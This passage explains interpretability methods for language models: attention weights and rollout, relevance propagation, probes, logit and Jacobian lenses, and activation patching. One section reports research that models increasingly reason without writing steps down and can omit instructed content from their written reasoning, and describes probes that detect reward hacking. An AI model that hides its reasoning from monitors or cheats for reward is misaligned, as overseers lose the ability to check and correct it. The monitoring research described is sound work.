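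Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of α·f(x) in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads gave remarkably large weights to full stops, commas and the special marker that separates two passages. The vectors f(x) at those positions were short. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when there is no relevant information to retrieve. Rarer words also had longer vectors (correlation 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). Common words therefore contributed less because their vectors were shorter, which a heatmap of attention weights cannot show.

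Norm-weighted attention ranks tokens by the length of α·f(x), which corrects for this but still ignores direction. A long vector at right angles to v, the direction that separates "no" from "yes", adds nothing to the log-odds unless a later layer transforms it. Long vectors from S2 and S4 could also point in opposite directions and cancel.

Attention weights also connect hidden states, which no longer represent single words after the first layer. By the middle of the network, the hidden state at the full stop of S2 may hold the repair dates. If the dates then reach the last position from that hidden state, the heatmap highlights the full stop instead of the dates. Some computation also happens within a single position, without attention. An MLP could determine that 1950 falls between 1948 and 1952, and a model that fetched information from the same tokens but skipped this comparison could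 have the same heatmap.

### Combining heads and layers

A large model has too many heads for anyone to inspect every heatmap, so researchers combine the attention weights. The simplest method is to average them over all heads and layers. One model in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) has 32 layers with 36 heads each, or 1,152 heads. If one head put all its weight on S2 and the others put none there, the average weight on S2 would be less than 0.001.

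*Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives an example of this problem. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, read a summary of an American football game and gave the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances the model mentioned in its answer, 27, 21 and 25 yards. Two heads in other layers attended to unrelated text, and the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

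Averaging also ignores the order of the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. It averages the heads within each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix, and multiplies the matrices from all layers:

R = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1, with A_l = 0.5·W_l + 0.5·I

Here W_l is the matrix of averaged attention weights in layer l. The identity matrix I represents the residual stream, through which each position keeps its existing information.

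Suppose a prompt has three tokens and the model has two identical layers, with these attention weights:

- Token 1: (1, 0, 0)
- Token 2: (0.5, 0.5, 0)
- Token 3: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)

Mixing with the identity changes the rows to (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.3, 0.15, 0.55). Multiplying the last row by this matrix gives the last token's rollout. Token 2's share is 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.195, and the last token's own share is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025.

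| Scores for the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in one layer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Two layers multiplied, no identity | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Attention rollout | 0.5025 | 0.195 | 0.3025 |
| Attention flow | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Rollout ranks token 3 above token 2, reversing their order in the raw weights. The reversal comes entirely from assuming a half share for the identity. If that share were below about 0.40, token 2 would rank higher. How much of its earlier content a position actually keeps depends on the length and direction of the vectors each layer adds, and rollout uses neither.

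The last row of the table shows Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow. It treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from the last position back to each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so the scores needn't add up to one. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the prompt's length, which makes the method impractical for long prompts.

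Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They ranked the words by raw attention, attention rollout and attention flow, then compared each ranking with the effect of blanking out each word in turn. In the final layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller in a larger model, a version of BERT trained to classify sentiment. For that model they compared the rankings with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

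Rollout has a further problem in models that generate text from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that rollout passes to it stays there. With twelve layers like the two above, rollout would give token 1 a share of 0.976, regardless of the prompt's content. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and say that anyone applying rollout to such models should correct for it first.

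Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) generalize this point in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. They define a coefficient for how much the rows of a rollout matrix differ, and show that when it is small, every position has nearly the same scores. This convergence results from multiplying such matrices, so it is not evidence that the model has learned anything. In transformers that predict a person's age from blood measurements, they did find different profiles for trained and untrained networks. But they describe rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads and say explicitly that it is not a causal explanation.

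Rollout's scores also don't depend on which answer they are supposed to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes of image classifiers. In the bridge example, the same scores would have to explain both why the model answered "no" and why it didn't answer "yes". *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models by adding the answer to the prompt and using the attention from the answer's tokens. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, this version of rollout had an average precision of 23.1 out of 100 at finding the relevant text. AtMan's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the answer, had 73.7.

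### Gradients and relevance

A gradient is specific to the answer because it measures how fast the log-odds of "no" would change if one number in the network changed slightly. The calculation passes through the MLPs and value vectors as well as the attention weights. It requires one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust a network's parameters. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. With S2 and S4 both in the passage, the log-odds might barely respond to a slight change in either, much as deleting them one at a time gives scores of only 0.4 and 0.3.

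Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score of the model's answer. It passes the score back one layer at a time as relevance, splitting each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the relevance scores in every layer are meant to add up to the same total. Early versions for transformers applied these rules only in the attention blocks and passed no relevance through the MLPs.

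AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the rules to attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of it that multiplies each input by a modified gradient:

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃z

Here z is the output to be explained, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The tilde marks a gradient computed with altered rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation steps. The calculation still takes one backward pass.

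Fixing the total of the scores doesn't determine how to divide it. If the scores for the bridge had to add up to the log-odds of 3.0, S2 could get 1.6 and S4 1.4, or S4 could get all 3.0. The division depends on the method's rules for assigning scores, and researchers still disagree about those rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing versions lack attribution to token positions. An investigator can check the scores against the effects of deletions, but the two can differ, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about such cases.

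### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses deletions to work out which heads to count. It gives a source s, such as a sentence, the score

score(s) = Σ θ_lh · a_lh(s)

where a_lh(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the source while the model writes its answer, and θ_lh is a coefficient for that head. Plain averaging would make all the coefficients equal. AT2 learns them from 2,000 training examples, with 32 random ablations of each, so that the summed scores of the remaining sources predict how probable the original answer stays. It doesn't cut text out of the prompt. It blocks attention to the chosen tokens in every head and layer, which is enough to remove their influence.

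This makes AT2 a surrogate with attention weights as its inputs. It learns one coefficient per attention head and reuses these coefficients for new prompts, whereas a local surrogate must be fitted again each time. Training AT2 takes 64,000 runs of the model, the same number as fitting 2,000 local surrogates with 32 deletions each. After that, a new explanation takes less than half the time of a single run, even when AT2 must recompute attention weights that the software discarded to save memory.

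On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of new ablations about as well as local surrogates fitted to many ablations. It beat gradients and average attention, and it did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand. When a model had to answer from several passages, most of them irrelevant, dropping the passages AT2 scored low improved its answers more than dropping those scored low by a surrogate fitted to 32 deletions.

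These results show that attention weights contain usable information about what an answer depends on. They don't show that the heads with large coefficients caused the answer, because a head may attend to the right sentence while other components produce the answer. AT2 also can't represent the interaction of −3.3 between S2 and S4, because it adds up separate scores. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies a similar method to a model that reasons about images, but collects the attention patterns only from examples the model answered correctly. An engineer investigating a wrong answer would have to check that the same heads mattered in that case.

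### The 2019 dispute

Researchers doubted attention heatmaps well before AT2. In the best-known challenge, *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Most of their models were recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, updating a running state as they went. A single attention layer then combined the states into one vector for the final decision. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

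Jain and Wallace left out each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the attention weights. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the datasets, the average τ was between 0.05 and 0.44, so the rankings agreed on roughly 53% to 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The attention weights agreed only slightly better with rankings by gradient, with τ between 0.08 and 0.47. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, τ for the gradient rankings rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

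That contrast suggests why attention weights can fail as explanations. A recurrent network's state at one word can contain information from every other word, so a weight on that state is not a weight on the word itself. The same applies to a transformer's hidden states.

Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model had attended to "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Across whole datasets, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classification by no more than 0.01. They often found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of about 0.69, the value for weights with no overlap. One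 exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words in the medical notes seem to decide those cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether the weights in the last attention layer correctly ranked that layer's inputs by importance. In models that sorted questions by topic or reviews by rating, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and ran the final step again. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item did, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the model's decision.

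That finding alone is weak evidence against attention, because several sentences may each be enough for the decision, like S2 and S4. Serrano and Smith make the same point about questions on sport. A better test is to remove items in order of importance and count how many removals it takes to change the decision. For ten of the sixteen models that mixed information between words, ordering by gradient took fewer removals than ordering by attention in more than half the texts. In all sixteen, the gradient order took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models that didn't mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

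Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but disputed the experiments with altered weights. To test whether the models needed attention at all, they first retrained the models with every word weighted equally and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On one news task the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there could hardly have shown anything. On the diabetes task it fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

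They then tested whether the original weights were useful outside their own network by giving them to a simpler model, which processed each word separately and had to combine the words with those fixed weights. For diabetes, this model scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights were evidently higher for important words.

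"Attention is not not Explanation" mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each weight as if it could be set freely, whereas a real network computes its weights from the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole new networks to match the original predictions while using attention as differently as possible. This worked on all four datasets they tried. On film reviews, the new network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention weights had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original's. The new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts, and most worked poorly when a simpler model was made to use them. On the diabetes data, the simpler model's F1 score was only 0.503 with the new weights.

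Later work questioned how widely this experiment's findings apply. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the new network had to copy the original's mistakes too, which pushes it towards similar patterns and similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the training method failed to produce different attention on question answering and sentence inference.

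### Whether an explanation must be unique

The experimental results conflict less than the titles suggest. Both sides found that a model could make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights, and that in recurrent networks the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that the trained weights were far from arbitrary. The two sides still disagreed about what an explanation has to do.

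Jain and Wallace argue that if a model makes the same prediction with its attention weights on "waste" as with them on "was", nobody can say that it made the prediction because it attended to "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers *an* explanation, which isn't false just because another one exists. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several valid explanations, but they think a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that it is reasonable to require a unique explanation if attention is supposed to make the link between input and prediction fully understandable.

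Whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on which claim the heatmap is supposed to support. One such claim is that the prediction depended on attention to "waste". Changing the attention weights inside the same network tests this directly. If the prediction stays the same, the claim is wrong for that layer, at least when nothing else changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained alternatives are different networks, so even when their predictions match the original network's, they are no evidence of how the original reached them. They do show that matching predictions are not enough to tell which attention pattern produced them.

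All this evidence comes from small networks, mostly classifiers with one attention layer before a single decision. A generative model has hundreds of heads spread over dozens of layers, and each layer processes the output of earlier ones. Serrano and Smith cautioned that other kinds of attention might behave differently, and that checking whether the decision changes is too crude a test for a model that chooses among thousands of words.

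### Single heads in generative models

Research on generative models has moved towards studying individual heads with an identifiable function. An induction head matches the current token to an earlier occurrence and attends to the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. In the bridge prompt, such a head at "1950" in the question would attend to "called" in S4, because that word follows the earlier "1950". Its attention would fall on the right sentence, but other heads would have to supply "closed". *Learning to Attribute with Attention* also cites work on retrieval heads, which copy information directly from the context.

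Researchers test whether an attention head matters by removing it and seeing what changes. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study that set the outputs of BERT's 144 heads to zero one at a time and found that most contributed little. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) scored heads using relevance propagation and reported that specialised heads matter most and the rest can be removed. Zeroing a head can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers substitute the head's average output.

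Redundancy complicates these tests as well, since two heads that do the same job can each look unimportant when tested alone. A prompt that makes the effect larger can help. In the full bridge passage, blocking all attention to S4 should have about the same effect as deleting it, lowering the log-odds from 3.0 to 2.7, and any one head's share of that drop would be hard to detect. If S2 is removed first, the same block should lower the log-odds from 2.6 to −1.0. An investigator could then block attention to S4 in one or a few heads at a time to see which account for the drop. This would show which heads carried information from S4 when S2 was absent, but the model might not rely on them when S2 is present.

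### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) took the opposite approach and increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They were testing whether these function words act as relays that help a model retain earlier text. If attention to them were what mattered, more of it should help. They added a constant to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in every head and layer.

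The strongest setting used a constant of 2.0, which multiplies a function word's weight relative to any other word's by about 7.4. Because the weights must add up to one, the average attention to function words rose by much less, between 16% and 24%. GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 showed no reliable benefit. In OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, the measure of decline over distance improved by 2.8 percentage points at 15 tokens but worsened by 1.5 points at 40, and the effects cancelled overall. The three-billion-parameter Llama got worse by up to 5 points.

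The study improves on the 2019 experiments in one respect, because it confirmed that attention had moved in generative models before looking for an effect. But it checked this only at a distance of five tokens, and many of the cases where the expected benefit did not appear were at 40 to 90 tokens. The largest model had about three billion parameters, and the results for both Llama models come from two random seeds each. The study also changed attention in the same way in every head. If heads differ as much as AT2's coefficients suggest, a uniform change could help some and disrupt others. The result is therefore evidence against using average attention as a guide to what matters, but much weaker evidence against using the weights of particular heads.

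When two models had to recall a name from several similar facts, the one that kept more attention at long range did better. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors 84% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the smaller Llama. OPT's attention also declined less, by 82% compared with Llama's 90%. These figures don't support one of Dangal and Shakya's supporting arguments, that the recall results are contrary to what the decline in attention would predict.

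Dangal and Shakya also found that adding commas at likely clause boundaries harmed later predictions less than adding random content words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007 and random words by 0.029. A new comma gives the model another position at which to compute a hidden state, while extra attention only gives more weight to existing states. They conclude that function words help through what their hidden states contain, not through the attention they receive. The comparison is confounded because the random words also went into random places, where they may have broken up phrases that the commas left intact.

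## Reading and changing the model's hidden states

Attention weights don't show what the hidden states contain. Some researchers hold that evidence about a model's reasoning has to come from those states, because a model can work out an intermediate step without writing it down. In the bridge example, the model might first determine that the bridge was closed in 1950 and then choose "no", but the user sees only the "no". A surrogate can show that the answer depended on S2 and S4, but it would look the same whether or not the model took that intermediate step.

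### Steps a model doesn't write down

Recent models can do much more of their work without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve with no written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

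AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't show how often they omit such content in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

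In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without written steps, and that some changes to architecture also improved this ability. If that holds, ordinary progress in training will keep reducing how much of their reasoning models write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards immediate safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and Lindsey wants monitors that inspect hidden states directly.

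Such tests establish that a model took some steps inside the network. They don't establish that anyone can find those steps there.

### Linear probes

To train a probe, an investigator needs examples with known labels, such as passages about bridges that were open or closed in the year in question. The investigator runs the model on each passage, saves the hidden state h at one layer and position, and chooses weights w and a constant b so that

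P(closed | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is high for the closed bridges and low for the open ones. When w·h + b is 2, the probe gives "closed" a probability of 88%, and when it is −2, 12%. The language model itself doesn't change.

If the probe also works on new passages, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label. This supports the claim of presence, but the information may not be what the investigator had in mind. For example, if most of the passages about closed bridges contained the word "closed", the probe may detect only that word. A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself, so researchers compare its accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones.

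A probe can be useful for monitoring a behavior as long as the signal it detects reliably accompanies that behavior, even if the signal plays no part in causing it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task. The company trained probes to detect this signal as the model runs.

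Explaining an answer requires more than finding relevant information in the hidden states, because a model can fail to use information that is there. *Reading into VLM Hallucinations Using the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes such a failure in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The model did not use evidence about what a picture contained when it answered a yes/no question. With the same evidence, it answered almost perfectly when the question offered a choice, such as whether the object was a lamp or a dog. A probe trained to identify the picture's contents could have succeeded in both cases.

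### The logit lens

A lens needs no labels, because it uses the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns the final hidden state into probabilities for words, and applies it to the hidden state h_l of an earlier layer:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Here W_U is the matrix whose rows are the vectors u_t, and norm is the model's final rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to h_l. In the bridge example, the log-odds of "no" at layer l would be norm(h_l)·(u_no − u_yes), and an investigator could track how they change from layer to layer.

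*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, demonstrates the method on Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with 34 layers. The prompt ended with "the animal that spins webs has". Lower layers gave completions such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

The logit lens relies on every layer encoding words in the same way as the final layer. For example, hidden states might have only two numbers, with final vectors of (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "closed". If the later layers swap the two numbers, a middle-layer state of (3, 0) becomes (0, 3) at the final layer, which favours "closed". The logit lens skips the swap, so it gives "red".

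*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) corrects for such changes by training a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer, so that reading A_l·h_l + b_l gives a result close to the model's final prediction. This improves the prediction but can hide the steps that led to it. A tuned lens trained on questions like the one about the bridge could learn to output "no" for any state that usually leads to "no". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), the Anthropic study that introduced the Jacobian lens, found that on prompts requiring a step the model didn't write out, the tuned lens tended to show the final output instead of that step.

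### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in a hidden state would affect what the model writes, now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. In this case each entry gives how fast one number in the final hidden state at position t′ changes with one number in the hidden state at layer l and position t. The lens averages these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

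J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t, for t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

In the example with two numbers, J_l is the matrix that swaps them, so the lens turns (3, 0) into (0, 3) and correctly gives "closed". The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix.

The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. In the bridge prompt, strengthening the model's representation of "closed" would probably make "no" more likely, so a Jacobian for that prompt alone would link the representation to both words. Because few other texts connect the two words, averaging over a thousand prompts should mostly remove the link to "no" and keep the link to "closed" and related words.

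On Gemma, the J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, and the word ranked first in layers 22 to 24 before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The Anthropic study used Claude models and numbered the layers from 0 to 100. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it wrote only 49, but in the lens 21 ranked first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" while the model was writing "crookedly".

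A reading like this is still evidence only that something is present in the hidden state, not that it affects the answer. The lens is based on causal effects averaged over other texts, and the hidden state on this prompt may affect the answer differently or not at all. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the case of no effect to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

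### Clearer readings from early layers

In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens returns mostly noise. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* (2026) provides evidence that this is because the lens is inaccurate there, not because those layers contain nothing a lens could read. The Jacobian of an early layer has to be computed back through all the later layers, and errors can build up along the way.

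The R-lens uses the same formula but applies rules from layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, and the nonlinear function in each MLP as a fixed multiplier. Where an MLP multiplies two numbers, the R-lens gives each number half the credit. With inputs of 2 and 3, for example, multiplying each input by its gradient gives two scores of 6, but the product is also 6, so each score is halved to make them add up to the product.

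The comparison covered two-step questions, foreign-language prompts, short passages that evoke an unnamed concept, misspellings and rhymes. The measure was how often the expected word was among a lens's top ten. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each of the two architectures tested. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Given the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, and the J-lens only in layer 14.

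At layer 2 the model has hardly begun to process the question, so it may just associate "Japan" with sushi in any text. To check this, a test on 30 two-step questions removed the direction for the unwritten intermediate word from the hidden states near the end of the prompt. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell much more when the direction came from the R-lens than when it came from the J-lens or logit lens. The early readings therefore seem to include information that the models' answers depend on, at least on average.

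Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their J++ lens groups similar hidden states, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and combines the results with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readings. It also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out words that appear spuriously. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. The filter makes the list easier to read, but a word may now also be missing because the filter removed it.

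### Copying hidden states between runs

Suppose a J-lens shows "closed" at the last position of the bridge prompt, in layer 18 of 32. The word occurs twice in the passage, so it may simply be carried over from the text, or it may be a conclusion about 1950 that the model went on to use. Activation patching can help tell which.

The investigator writes a second passage with "open" in place of "closed" in both S2 and S4. If each word is a single token, all the other tokens keep their positions. Say the model now answers "yes", with log-odds of −2.0 for "no", compared with 3.0 for the original passage. The investigator runs the original passage again, but at layer 18 replaces the hidden state at the last position with the one from the "open" run. The remaining layers then continue as usual. The effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

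effect = (original − patched) / (original − second run)

If the patch lowers the log-odds to −1.5, the answer changes to "yes" and the effect is 4.5/5.0, or 0.9. This supports the claim of use, because the model must have used something in that hidden state. But the patch replaced the whole state, including any decision the model had already made in favour of "no". In the final layer, the same patch would reproduce the second run's answer exactly, however the model had reached it.

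If the log-odds fall only to 2.8, the effect is 0.04 and the model still answers "no". In that case, the word "closed" at that position was probably a by-product, or later layers read the same information from the passage again. When patching only the positions of S4, it is best to delete S2 from both passages, for the same reason as when blocking attention to S4.

A narrower patch changes only the word in question. Each row of W_U·J_l is a direction in the space of hidden states that belongs to one token. Let V be the matrix with the directions for "closed" and "open" as its columns. The Jacobian-lens study reads the hidden state's coordinates c along these two directions, swaps them, and writes the result back:

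c = V⁺·h

h_patched = h + V·(swap(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, separates the two coordinates when the directions overlap. If the coordinates are 4 for "closed" and 1 for "open", the patch subtracts three units of the "closed" direction and adds three of the "open" direction. It doesn't change the part of the hidden state at right angles to both directions.

If this swap at the last position changes the answer to "yes", the model used its representation of "closed" there. If only the whole-state patch changes the answer, the information that mattered lay outside those two directions. It could have been the finished decision, or "closed" in a form that the lens doesn't capture. Making the swap at every position instead would also alter the representations of the words in S2 and S4, which is close to editing the passage.

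A successful swap doesn't show whether the model compared dates, because both procedures could produce "closed" in layer 18. The investigator could repeat the reading on the passage without S4 and with later repair dates. Only a model that compares dates should then represent the bridge as open. Combined with the swap, this second reading would be evidence about one step of the procedure.

### Swapping concepts in Claude

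The Jacobian-lens study mostly used prompts in which the intermediate word never appears. In the simplest example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the answer changed to "6". Neither word occurs in the prompt, so the swap could not have worked by rewriting the prompt.

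They then tried 50 such two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate word with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the new word became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This was a demanding test, because the new answer had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. Still, the swap failed in 30–46% of trials, and in those cases the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

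One alternative explanation is that the "ant" direction already contains some of the answer "6", so the swap changes the answer directly. In that case, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". The researchers found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. This supports the claim that the model used the animal to reach the answer, and that it did so before it had the number of legs.

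*Verbalizable Representations* also tested whether the lens picks out the part of the hidden state that matters. The researchers built a separate probe for each intermediate concept by averaging the hidden states of prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split each probe into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part explained only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. On 90 questions, swapping the lens part gave the new answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder gave the new answer in only 6% of trials. The rest of the remainder's effect had evidently come from later layers turning it into the form the lens reads.

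The same swap can affect several kinds of question. When "China" replaced "France", Sonnet 4.5 gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail where the original word had appeared only weakly in the lens, so the strength of the reading gives some indication of whether a swap will work.

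A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the answer. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language for another in the model's hidden states. With "French" in place of "Spanish", the model identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so the readings alone could not show which tasks depended on it.

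### What removal damaged and spared

Each swap changed one concept. To find out how much the model relies on such representations in general, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would affect intermediate steps and not the answer. The strongest version of this test covered the widest range of layers.

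Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. Its performance on translation, summarisation, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, picking the odd word out of a list, and SQuAD, in which the model copies an answer from a passage. Most predictions in ordinary text also stayed the same, which makes it unlikely that the removal had simply broken the network.

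Performance fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, but not on factual questions with multiple-choice answers. Anthropic's summary lists the recall of simple facts among the spared abilities, which matches only the multiple-choice result. Whether a task was damaged may depend as much on having to produce an answer as on having to reason towards one.

On school mathematics problems, the removal did much more harm when the model had to answer immediately than when it wrote out its working. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model has less need to hold steps in its hidden states when it writes them out. This suggests that as models solve harder problems without writing out their steps, more of their reasoning will pass through the representations that the lens was designed to read.

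The bridge question is a borderline case, because copying "closed" from S4 resembles SQuAD, while comparing the dates in S2 requires an intermediate step. If the removal greatly reduced the log-odds of "no" with only S2 kept but hardly changed them with only S4 kept, the model would probably be using S2 in a way that needs an intermediate step. If the log-odds hardly changed in either case, date comparison would seem less likely.

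### Words and missing words

A J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it works best for concepts that a single token can express. No single token means "closed for repairs from 1948 to 1952", so an investigator would have to infer this from several words that could also describe something else. This limitation may explain the poor results with number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them along directions that differ from those of the number tokens. Other methods avoid this restriction. Sparse autoencoders learn their own features, and the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) generates whole descriptions of hidden states.

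Another objection is that the readings are a by-product of training to predict text. Every hidden state has to help predict some later word, so a lens built from effects on later words will always return words, whether or not the model reasons with them. The continuation of the Spanish passage supports this objection, because the lens returned a word that had no effect on the result. The objection is weaker against the swaps, because swapping a mere by-product would not change the answer from 8 legs to 6.

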